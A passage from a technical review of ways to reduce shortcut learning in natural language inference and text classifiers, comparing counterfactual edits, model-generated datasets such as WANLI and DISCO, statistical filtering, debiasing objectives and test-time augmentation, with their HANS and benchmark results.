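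More varied edits help in both tasks. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. Qiu and colleagues trained the language model T5 on SNLI with one to four edits per original pair, using an added training objective that compares examples with each other. Average accuracy on MNLI and three stress tests rose from 58.6% with one edit to 64.5% with four. Training on 20,000 ordinary pairs gave 61.2%. However, the edited training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, which may explain some of the gain, and much of the advantage over the ordinary pairs came from the word overlap stress test.

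*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) found that looser rewrites by a language model sometimes improved generalisation in sentiment classification more than minimal edits by humans.

Results for sexism and hate speech detection are closer to those for sentiment. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on equal amounts of data with and without human edits. RoBERTa models trained with the edits did worse on test data similar to their training data but better on nearly all the other datasets. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Flan-T5, a larger model that Google had trained to follow instructions.

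The researchers also prompted ChatGPT with a few examples, without fine-tuning it, and it often did better than the fine-tuned models. They suspect that some of the older test sets were in its training data, since it did poorly on a sexism dataset published after its release.

A classifier can score better on average and still have the narrow focus that Joshi and He describe. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested sexism and hate speech classifiers on harmless sentences that mention gender or identity. Those trained on edited data wrongly flagged more of these sentences than those trained on unedited data. The problem was worst with edits that targeted the hateful or sexist content itself, perhaps because they taught the classifier to react to certain words regardless of context. A more varied set of edits reduced the false alarms.

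More recent projects, such as *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) and *COFFEQA* (2026), use edits that language models write.

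## Can language models generate the missing examples?

Human annotators who edit NLI pairs rarely reuse the premise's words in a new order, so their edits do little to stop models from relying on the overlap heuristic. Language models can write far more pairs, and researchers can choose which ones to request and keep. The most successful such dataset, WANLI, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS from 78% to 89%, though models trained only on WANLI did badly on some other tests. The main difficulty is that a language model can copy the shortcuts in the examples it is given and attach wrong labels to the pairs it writes.

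Most projects follow roughly the same steps. Researchers choose seed examples or describe a pattern they want, and a language model writes new pairs or edits old ones. A program then discards pairs that are malformed, copied or likely to teach a shortcut. People or another model assign or check the labels. The researchers then train a classifier on the remaining pairs, alone or mixed with an existing dataset.

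### Deciding which correlations are spurious

A program can only filter out shortcuts if someone has defined them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict definition in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language understanding task, no simple feature should carry any information about the label by itself. If x is such a feature and y a label, p(y|x) should be the same for every label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

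The argument is that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" occurs more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but it can also be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. A classifier that does so has learned something about how reviewers write, which is useful for sorting reviews but is not evidence that the classifier understands them.

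Datasets written by people will not meet this condition. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source but rejects some of them. When a word appears with the less expected of two labels, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws another. The probability that a remaining example containing the word has the expected label is then 1/(2 − r), which is 52.6% instead of 50% when r is 0.1. Collecting more examples from the same writers leaves the bias in place and makes it easier to detect.

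To detect it, they use a standard statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative, which is 1/3 for NLI. If 43% of the pairs containing a particular word are entailments, z is about 2 for 100 pairs and about 20 for 10,000. Complete word overlap in MNLI has a z of about 58 for entailment, calculated from McCoy and colleagues' counts.

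Gardner and colleagues tested the roughly 28,000 different words in SNLI. Testing that many words calls for a strict threshold, a z of about 5. Many words exceeded it, including ordinary words such as "to" and "for", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment. They then gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the words with the highest z for that label than for those with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this is only a rough guide to what the model does with whole sentences.

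The same analysis yields the rule that edits should flip the label about half the time for each feature. In a set of edited film reviews where every edit flipped the label, single words predicted the label about as strongly as in the originals. In edited BoolQ questions, where the median flip rate was 43%, almost no word significantly predicted the label. The proof assumes that features vary independently, which Gardner and colleagues admit is unrealistic for text, so they offer the rule as a guideline.

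### Filtering generated pairs with the z-statistic

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) built a filter from this statistic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI or MNLI to generate a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis. Many of the labels were wrong at first, so they also trained GPT-2 to give each real hypothesis a low probability when paired with an incorrect label. They then removed pairs whose label was unlikely according to a RoBERTa model trained on the original dataset.

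The z-filter processes the remaining pairs in batches. For each label, it finds the features with the highest z in the dataset built so far and rejects any new pair with that label and any of those features. The features are single words and pairs of adjacent words, hypothesis length, word overlap, and the predictions of a BERT model given only the hypothesis. If high overlap predicts entailment, the filter rejects further high-overlap entailments but can still accept high-overlap non-entailments, which are the counterexamples that MNLI lacks.

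This filter rejected about 85% of the pairs from the SNLI generator, which had learned the dataset's shortcuts along with its style. Adding the unfiltered pairs to the dataset would have strengthened those shortcuts. To reduce the number of rejected pairs, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator again, rewarding the kinds of pair the filter accepts and penalizing the words that caused rejections.

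The table gives average results for BERT over five runs, with standard deviations for HANS. MNLI-hard contains the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | MNLI | MNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 382,702 | 54.4% (±2.6) | 83.9% | 76.4% |
| MNLI and filtered generated pairs | 744,326 | 62.6% (±5.9) | 84.7% | 79.0% |
| Filtered MNLI and filtered generated pairs | 744,200 | 67.7% (±3.5) | 82.6% | 78.9% |

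The generated pairs nearly doubled the training set, which may account for some of the gain. But the two augmented sets are equally large, and the one in which MNLI was also filtered led to better results on HANS, so filtering probably helped too. The gain was smaller for a large RoBERTa model, whose score rose from 75.7% to 78.7% when the researchers added filtered pairs to all of MNLI. These are overall HANS scores, so some of the improvement could come from models answering "entailment" less often.

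### The limits of balancing

A filter can balance single features and still leave shortcuts in their combinations. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four short reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

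Balancing the pairs as well would require "very good" to be negative as often as positive, which leaves nothing to learn. More generally, if the longest text in a dataset has n features, balancing every combination of up to n features removes all the information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every shortcut and keep enough information. They also leave open whether an algorithm could find that amount.

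They also argue that complete balancing is undesirable because people rely on defaults when the context is incomplete. An elephant is normally taller than a zebra, though a story could contain a giant zebra. A model trained on data without such regularities would have no sensible default. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers have good reason to stop models from using.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization, so their argument doesn't count against Wu and colleagues' more limited filter. Their argument also applies less to removing the overlap heuristic than to removing common sense, because a model doesn't need a default based on shared words when the premise already states who paid whom.

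Their alternatives include adding examples with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and letting models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier a sentence in which the writer was greatly surprised that a film differed from expectations. The sentence does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence. They also suggest replacing large-scale fine-tuning with a few examples or none, which would expose models to fewer of the patterns that annotators leave in the data.

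### WANLI: imitating difficult examples

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) assumed that the most useful MNLI examples are those that are ambiguous to a model, meaning its confidence in the right label varies a lot during training. They did not specify any shortcut in advance. Gardner and colleagues had found that the ambiguous part of SNLI contains far fewer words that predict a label than a random sample of the same size.

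They built the dataset in four steps:

1. They trained a large RoBERTa model on MNLI and took seeds from the most ambiguous quarter of the data. For each seed, they found the four examples with the same label that were closest to it in the model's internal representation. These groups often shared a type of reasoning, such as inferring from the share of parts without defects how many have one.
2. They showed each group to GPT-3 Curie, the second-largest version of OpenAI's 2020 language model, and had it write five more pairs like them. One result was the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" with the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".
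3. They removed copies and malformed pairs, then kept the half that seemed most ambiguous. To estimate this without retraining, they ran saved versions of the RoBERTa model from different points in training on each new pair and measured how much its probabilities changed.
4. Two online workers independently labeled each pair, and could revise or reject it. Of 118,724 pairs, 107,885 remained, and workers had revised only 3.5% of those.

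Liu and colleagues then trained large RoBERTa models on several datasets and tested the models on data from other sources. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the task in FEVER is to check claims against Wikipedia. The BIG-Bench set combines four small entailment tests.

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | QNLI | BIG-Bench | ANLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
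| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 52.7% | 64.7% | 32.4% | 68.3% |
| MNLI and Wu and colleagues' pairs | 754,000 | 80.5% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 33.4% | 68.7% |
| MNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 36.8% | 70.8% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 81.4% | 85.2% | 41.1% | 70.1% |

A model trained on WANLI alone beat one trained on MNLI on all eight outside tests, with about a quarter as many training pairs. A new bias towards "non-entailment" cannot fully explain its score of 89.3% on HANS. Even if the model got every example in the non-entailment half right, it would need 78.6% on the entailment half to reach that score.

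Adding MNLI to WANLI reduced the HANS score by 7 points, as one would expect if MNLI's many examples that fit the heuristic outweigh the new ones that do not. But Liu and colleagues could not afford to rebuild the dataset with individual steps changed, so it is unclear how much of WANLI's gain came from the choice of seeds, the generator, the filter or the human labels.

### DISCO: editing one phrase of the premise

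WANLI still needed two people to read every pair. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) automated the whole process and edited existing pairs instead of generating new ones. It started with ambiguous SNLI examples and used a parser to split each premise into phrases. For each phrase, a later version of GPT-3 proposed a replacement meant to give the pair a particular new label. In an invented example, the hypothesis is "The woman is outdoors", and changing the premise from "A woman is reading a book" to "A woman is reading in the park" turns a neutral pair into an entailment.

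A program discarded replacements that repeated the instructions, used negation words to flip the label, or produced too much overlap between premise and hypothesis. A second model, DeBERTa, then checked the label. If P and P′ are the old and new premises, H is the hypothesis and l′ is the intended new label, the check measures how much the edit raises that label's probability:

Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H)

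The researchers kept edits with a large increase, leaving 75,000 examples. They then compared large RoBERTa models trained on these and on other data. The stress tests in the table come from Naik and colleagues.

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | Stress tests | MNLI-hard | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| Part of SNLI and human edits | 108,330 | 65.5% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 72.8% |
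| Part of SNLI and DISCO | 165,418 | 70.1% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 73.1% | 72.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| All of SNLI and Wu and colleagues' pairs | 1,142,475 | 68.3% | 75.4% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| WANLI | 102,885 | 89.4% | 56.5% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| WANLI and DISCO | 177,885 | 87.4% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Adding DISCO to part of SNLI improved results on every test in the table, most clearly on the stress tests. It also made models more consistent. On the human-edited pairs, they labeled both the original and the edited version correctly in 64.1% of cases, up from 59.1%.

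DISCO's gain of 4.3 points on HANS is less convincing because it could be chance. The large RoBERTa models that Wu and colleagues trained on MNLI had a standard deviation of 2.8 points on HANS between runs, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The loss of 4.8 points from adding Wu and colleagues' pairs to SNLI could also be chance. Training on all of SNLI, without any generated data, gave a higher HANS score than DISCO did.

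DISCO's filter may explain why the method did not improve performance on HANS more. It discards pairs with too much overlap, which removes counterexamples to the heuristic as well as examples that support it. Wu and colleagues' filter can keep the counterexamples because it uses overlap and label together.

The two research groups got almost the same high HANS score with WANLI, so the result is much less likely to be chance. However, the model that did best on HANS did worst on the stress tests. One possible reason is that only 15% of WANLI's pairs are contradictions. HANS does not distinguish contradictions from neutral pairs, so confusing the two doesn't hurt a model's score there, but it does lower accuracy on the stress tests. Adding DISCO to WANLI recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced the HANS score by only 2 points.

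### Wrong labels and new shortcuts

WANLI is short of contradictions because GPT-3 often failed to write one when shown five examples, although Liu and colleagues chose equal numbers of seeds for each label. They suggest this is because GPT-3's training text consisted mostly of sentences that agree with one another. If they had given each new pair its seed's label, many pairs would have been wrongly labeled as contradictions.

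DISCO had similar trouble. Chen and colleagues had three workers label each of 510 examples and used the majority label. The intended label was right for 83.1% of the generated edits, about the same as for human edits (82.6%). For edits meant to produce a contradiction, the label was right for 76% to 79% of the generated edits and 86% of the human ones. However, the generated edits were much more varied and used simple tricks like adding "not" less often.

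Some of these errors are really ambiguities. WANLI's workers disagreed about whether a crime rate that fell "by almost half" had fallen by half, and whether a disaster made a city better if the rebuilt city is beautiful. In such cases, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random.

Generated data can also contain its own shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on a version of WANLI with equal numbers of each label and 49.6% on an equally large part of MNLI. Guessing would score 33%, so WANLI's hypotheses still help predict the label, though less than MNLI's do. A classifier that saw only WANLI's premises scored 42.9%, whereas MNLI's premises cannot help predict the label because each one appears with all three labels. The words that predict WANLI's labels are mostly different from those in MNLI, and some, like "second" and "was", have no obvious connection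 to any label. Liu and colleagues think GPT-3 may have picked up small differences between the prompts for each label.

These error rates come from 2022 models. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but that does not necessarily make their data less slanted. In Zhang and Pavlick's 1.8 million pairs from Llama 2, described earlier, complete overlap predicted entailment about as well as it does in MNLI. Researchers also still check the edits of much stronger models. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus changed only the person's gender in short biographies. Claude Sonnet judged each rewrite, Opus had one chance to correct a failure, and a program ran five more checks, such as whether the length had changed too much.

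### Generated examples without labels

One way to avoid wrong labels is to ignore the generator's labels. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023) does this using knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each label. The student's error on an example is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities, so the example doesn't need a label.

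Their main experiment tested models on unfamiliar genres. GPT-3 wrote 47,955 sentence pairs for four MNLI genres from brief descriptions such as "a popular magazine article", and the researchers used them to train student models on SNLI. When a very small version of BERT learned from GPT-3's intended labels, its accuracy on MNLI fell by about 9 points compared with ordinary training. When it learned from a BERT teacher's probabilities instead, the same pairs raised its accuracy by 1 to 2 points over ordinary distillation. The bad labels barely affected accuracy on SNLI (78.2% with them and 78.3% without), so testing on SNLI alone would not have revealed the drop on MNLI.

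For the overlap heuristic, Stacey and Rei generated a much smaller set. GPT-3 wrote a short sentence containing one of 60 conjunctions. A program removed the conjunction and shuffled the remaining words, and GPT-3 used them to write a second sentence. GPT-3 also screened out pairs that were incoherent or had the same meaning. This left 4,695 pairs with high overlap, some of them entailments and some not.

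A large RoBERTa model trained on MNLI was the teacher, and DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, was the student.

| Model or method | Added examples | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | None | 89.6% | 76.6% |
| Student without distillation | None | 83.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinary distillation | None | 84.1% | 61.8% |
| Distillation with the overlap pairs | 4,695 | 84.3% | 65.1% |
| Distillation on the overlap pairs alone | 4,695 | 81.6% | 68.3% |
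| Earlier method that alters MNLI examples | About 393,000 | 87.2% | 68.6% |

Adding the overlap pairs to ordinary distillation raised the HANS score by about 3 points without lowering MNLI accuracy. Distilling on those pairs alone reduced MNLI accuracy but gave almost the same HANS score as the earlier method, which used over 80 times as many added examples. The runs with overlap pairs also used several teachers instead of one, which may account for part of the gain. Stacey and Rei did about as well without generating any examples, reaching 65.9% on HANS by repeating the training examples that models had got wrong.

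The teacher, a large RoBERTa model, gets almost a quarter of HANS wrong, and the student learns to imitate its mistakes on similar pairs. Training on the teacher's labels can bring a small model closer to a large one, but it is unlikely to remove a heuristic that both share.

### Editing the input at test time

Matton and colleagues use generated edits without adding them to any training set. Their method, counterfactual test-time augmentation, takes a text that a model is about to classify and makes one version for each possible value of a known shortcut. If the shortcut is a person's gender, one version describes a man and the other a woman. The model classifies each version, and the method averages its predictions:

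f(x) = Σ wₛ M(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the version of the text with shortcut value s, M(xₛ) is the model's probability for it, and wₛ is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

The researchers prove that, with the right weights, this average is the best possible predictor that does not depend on the shortcut. The right weight for each value of the shortcut is how often that value appeared with that kind of content in the training data. For example, suppose that 95% of the paralegals in the training data are women and 95% of the attorneys are men, with equal numbers of each occupation. If everything in a biography except gender suggests a 70% chance that the person is a paralegal, the model will put that chance at 98% for the female version and 11% for the male one. The right weights are 0.68 for the female version and 0.32 for the male one, which give an average of 0.68 × 98% + 0.32 × 11% = 70%.

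A user normally can't see the training data and so can't calculate these weights. Equal weights give 54% here, which is too low, but Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights still rank texts in the right order. In log-odds, changing the shortcut shifts every prediction by a constant,

λ(s) = log [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)]

so a text with stronger evidence for the label always gets a higher average. The alternative is to weight each version by how probable the model finds its text, which recovers the right weights if the model's probabilities match the training data and the edits differ only in the shortcut. A procedure called Select-CTTA uses three checks on unlabeled test data to decide whether to trust these weights, and otherwise uses equal ones.

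The proofs assume that the editor changes only the shortcut, that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, and that only the link between shortcut and label differs at test time. Real models and editors will not fully meet these conditions, so the researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the models had to tell paralegals from attorneys. In the other, they graded solutions to mathematics problems, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data with a strong shortcut, then reversed its link to the label in the test data.

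The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Maths, trained on all text | Maths, trained on answers only | Occupation, trained on all text | Occupation, trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
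| Weights from the model | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data, no edits | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

On occupation, Select-CTTA ranked examples about as well as fine-tuning on balanced data, in which the shortcut predicted nothing. On maths, it did slightly better than balanced fine-tuning when the models trained on all the text, and clearly worse when they trained only on the answers. With answer-only training, its probabilities were also less accurate on both tasks. Select-CTTA needs no labeled data or access to the model's weights, but the model has to classify several versions of every input.

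Removing the shortcut lowers scores when the shortcut still works. On maths test data with the same pattern as the training data, the models trained on all text scored 0.96 without edits and 0.73 with Select-CTTA.

The method also requires someone to know the shortcut and be able to change it without changing the content. Gender and a user's opinion meet that condition fairly well. Matton and colleagues did not test NLI. Word overlap would be harder to edit there, because it is often impossible to rewrite a hypothesis using only the premise's words without changing its meaning.

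## Does augmentation work better than changing the training method or the model?

Other remedies change how a model learns from the existing data, or replace the model with a better one, instead of adding data. Some score higher overall on HANS than syntactic augmentation, mostly because they do better on the subsequence and constituent cases, which the added sentences did not target. Augmentation does about as well on the lexical overlap cases.

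| Method | What researchers change | Must they know the heuristic in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic augmentation | They add counterexamples | Yes |
| Training beside a biased model | The training objective | Usually |
| Further training on forgotten examples | The emphasis on each example | No |
| Filtering out easy examples | They remove data | No |
| Retraining the last layer | The final layer, using balanced data | Yes |
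| A larger or better pretrained model | The model | No |

Only augmentation creates new counterexamples. The other methods mostly rely on those already in the training data, and MNLI has only a few hundred.

### Training beside a biased model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, begin by training a small model that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, this was a linear classifier with five inputs, including whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They then train BERT beside it. If p stands for BERT's probabilities and b for the biased model's, the combined prediction is

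p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

In a method called a product of experts, they multiply the two probabilities for each label and rescale the results to add up to 1. They train only BERT, to make the combined prediction correct, and use it alone at test time.

A simplified case with two labels shows why it helps. Suppose that nine in ten pairs with complete overlap are entailments, and that the biased model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 for all of them while BERT gives it 0.5. The combined probability of entailment is then 0.9. Each example pushes BERT towards the right label with a strength of 1 minus the combined probability of that label, which is 0.1 for an entailed pair and 0.9 for a non-entailed one. Because entailed pairs are nine times as common, the pushes cancel out, leaving no net push towards associating overlap with entailment. In ordinary training, every pair would push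 with a strength of 0.5, so the net push would be towards entailment.

The mathematical justification assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this is false by adding two artificial markers to MNLI pairs. One usually indicated the label, and the other showed whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was unreliable, the trained model gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, instead of the 33% expected from an unbiased model, because it had learned to cancel out the biased model's contribution.

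Their alternative, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust the biased one on each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

Here g(x) is a positive number that the main model computes from the example. With the two markers, accuracy was 75.8% for learned-mixin, 71.9% for the product of experts and 63.2% with neither method. However, the main model can set g(x) close to zero and learn the shortcut itself. A variant called learned-mixin +H discourages this by adding a penalty when the biased model has too little influence. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, so the variant's scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

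They also tried simple reweighting, which weights each example by 1 minus the probability the biased model assigns to the right label. In McCoy and colleagues' counts, 2,158 complete-overlap pairs support the heuristic and 261 contradict it. If the biased model had learned that 89% of such pairs are entailments, the supporting pairs would count as about 237 and the counterexamples as about 232. The heuristic would then be right only about half the time. Augmentation would need about 1,900 new counterexamples to reach the same balance.

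The table gives Clark and colleagues' results for BERT, averaged over eight runs. Each figure in the last three columns is the mean of the accuracies on the entailed and non-entailed cases.

| Method | MNLI | HANS overall | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 62.4% | 72.7% | 53.7% | 60.8% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 72.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
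| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 67.5% | 66.2% | 70.1% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 75.5% | 53.9% | 62.6% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 84.0% | 66.2% | 78.5% | 55.7% | 64.2% |

Reweighting had the best overall score but did not make BERT better at telling entailed from non-entailed overlap cases. It raised accuracy on the non-entailed cases from 49% to 77% and lowered it on the entailed ones from 96% to 68%, so BERT only became less inclined to answer "entailment". On the other two heuristics, reweighting did help BERT tell the cases apart. Learned-mixin +H showed nearly the opposite pattern, with most of its gain on overlap.

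Reweighting also needs some examples that the shortcut gets wrong. In another artificial test, a marker ruled out one of the three labels but did not show which of the other two was right. The biased model assigned the right label a probability of about 50% for nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal. Reweighting reached 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for the product of experts.

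Augmentation can do far better than any of these methods when researchers can generate examples like those in the test. On Adversarial SQuAD, learned-mixin +H raised the F1 score from 42.5 to 51.8 but lowered the score on ordinary questions from 80.6 to 75.9. Training on Wang and Bansal's varied distractors had brought a similar model to about 77, with a much smaller drop on ordinary questions. Clark and colleagues accept that adding such examples easily solves these challenge sets, but they wanted to see how much a general description of the shortcut could achieve without them.

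*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) obtains a biased model without such a description. It trains a weak model on the ordinary data, assuming the model will pick up whatever shortcuts the data contains. It then trains the main model alongside the weak one through a product of experts.

### Further training on forgotten examples

*Robust Natural Language Inference Models with Example Forgetting* (Yaghoobzadeh, Tachet and colleagues, 2019) also uses weak models to find hard examples. The researchers trained two weak models on MNLI for five passes, one that ignored word order and one that was a small recurrent network. An example counts as forgettable if a model gets it right after one pass and wrong after a later one, or never gets it right. The recurrent network had 76,270 forgettable examples, from which the researchers took 46,740 with equal numbers of each label.

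They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, then for three more passes on the forgettable examples alone. HANS accuracy rose from 58.3% to 74.0% in the best of three runs, with a mean of 73.7%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.5%. Further training on 46,740 random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 60.9%, so the choice of examples mattered more than the extra training. The method also raised the HANS accuracy of a larger version of BERT from 72.3% to 77.5%.

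The ordinary examples were still necessary. BERT models trained only on the recurrent network's forgettable examples scored 54.0% on HANS and 66.8% on MNLI. Models trained only on the examples that BERT itself forgot did worse, scoring 38.9% on MNLI, compared with 75.7% for a random set of the same size. Emphasizing hard examples also has a known risk, because some may be mislabeled.

### The comparison on HANS

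Min and colleagues collected HANS results for several of these methods alongside their own. The table below includes two other methods that use a biased model: DRiFt by He and colleagues, and a product of experts by Mahabadi and Henderson. It also includes HUBERT, a version of BERT designed to be more sensitive to syntax. O, S and C stand for overlap, subsequence and constituent.

| Method | Overall | Entailed: O | S | C | Non-entailed: O | S | C |
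|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Forgotten examples | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Clark and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Product of experts | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| DRiFt | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| HUBERT | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
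| 405 inversions | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1,215 inversions | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 405 inversions and passives | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Two of the highest scores need correcting. Min and colleagues label the 0.69 as learned-mixin +H, but its six component scores are those of Clark and colleagues' reweighting method, and Clark and colleagues' learned-mixin +H scored 0.66. The 0.74 for forgotten examples is the best of three runs, and a later version of that paper reports about 0.705.

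On the overlap cases, the average of the entailed and non-entailed scores is 0.80 for forgotten examples, 0.78 for the mixture of inversions and passives, and 0.75 for the large inversion set. HUBERT scores highest, at 0.83. Forgotten examples have a much larger lead over augmentation on the other cases, averaging 0.66 on subsequences and 0.77 on constituents, compared with about 0.55 and 0.60 for the three augmentation sets. This makes sense, because swapping subject and object teaches a model little about subsequences, while emphasizing hard examples can bring out any kind of counterexample already in MNLI.

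The experiments also started from different baselines. Ordinary BERT scored 0.62 for Clark and colleagues, 0.58 for Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, and 0.57 for Min and colleagues. Reweighting reached a higher score than the mixture of inversions and passives, but it gained 7 points over its baseline while the mixture gained 8.

Min and colleagues call the comparison indirect for a different reason. They kept the model and the training procedure fixed to test how the number of syntactically informative examples affects BERT, whereas the other methods change one of the two. Augmentation also left MNLI accuracy unchanged, while further training on forgotten examples reduced it by 2 points.

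### Filtering out easy examples

AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) examined in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, removes examples that are too easy to predict. The researchers train RoBERTa on a tenth of the data and use it to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers. They then repeatedly split these examples at random, train simple linear classifiers on one part and test them on the other. Each example gets a predictability score:

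score = number of correct predictions / number of predictions

The program deletes the examples with the highest scores and repeats the process on the rest until too few examples score above a threshold. Researchers don't have to identify the shortcuts themselves, because any pattern a linear classifier can use raises the scores.

AFLite reduced SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The table shows the accuracy of a large RoBERTa model on the non-entailed half of HANS, averaged over five runs.

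| Training data | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| 182,000 random pairs | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 182,000 filtered pairs | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Le Bras and colleagues do not report results for the entailed half, so a weaker preference for "entailment" could explain some of the gain. Their ANLI results suggest that this preference does not explain the whole gain. After further training on ANLI's first round, the model first trained on filtered data scored 65.1% on that round, compared with 58.5% for the model first trained on all of SNLI.

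Filtering also removes good examples that happen to be easy. Human accuracy was 77.8% on the SNLI test pairs kept by a stricter version of the filter, compared with 88.1% on the original pairs.

### Four approaches on two tasks

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared extra datasets, augmentation, debiasing and filtering. For NLI, they used RoBERTa with SNLI as the main training set. The extra dataset was MNLI, the augmentation was EDA's random word edits, the debiasing method was learned-mixin +H, and the filter was AFLite. For question answering, they trained BERT on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and took the extra data from five other datasets. The "outside" columns give average accuracy on data from other sources, using ten sets of examples for NLI and six datasets for question answering.

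| Method | SNLI | NLI, outside | Natural Questions | Questions, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset only | 89.6% | 61.74% | 63.8% | 32.91% |
| Extra datasets | 87.8% | 63.30% | 65.1% | 42.69% |
| Augmentation | 87.2% | 63.14% | 63.8% | 32.35% |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.37% | 64.6% | 34.34% |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.75% | 49.6% | 21.38% |

Filtering has the best average accuracy on outside NLI test sets, but the whole gain comes from HANS. Accuracy rose by 5.7, 18.1 and 16.8 points on the three HANS heuristics and was unchanged on average on the other seven sets. The baseline and filtering scores on these sets are almost identical to those of Le Bras and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence. The HANS scores probably cover only non-entailed pairs. Extra data, augmentation and debiasing also gain almost entirely on HANS, by 4 to 6 points per heuristic, which is about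 as large as the variation between runs.

The fall from 89.6% to 62.6% on SNLI may be exaggerated. Le Bras and colleagues report the same 62.6% for a test set that had itself been filtered, which made it harder. Gokhale and colleagues' model trained on filtered data also scored 72.3% on one altered version of the SNLI test sentences, and altering sentences is unlikely to make them easier. But their ordinary model scored 89.4% on the same altered sentences, so filtering still did considerable harm.

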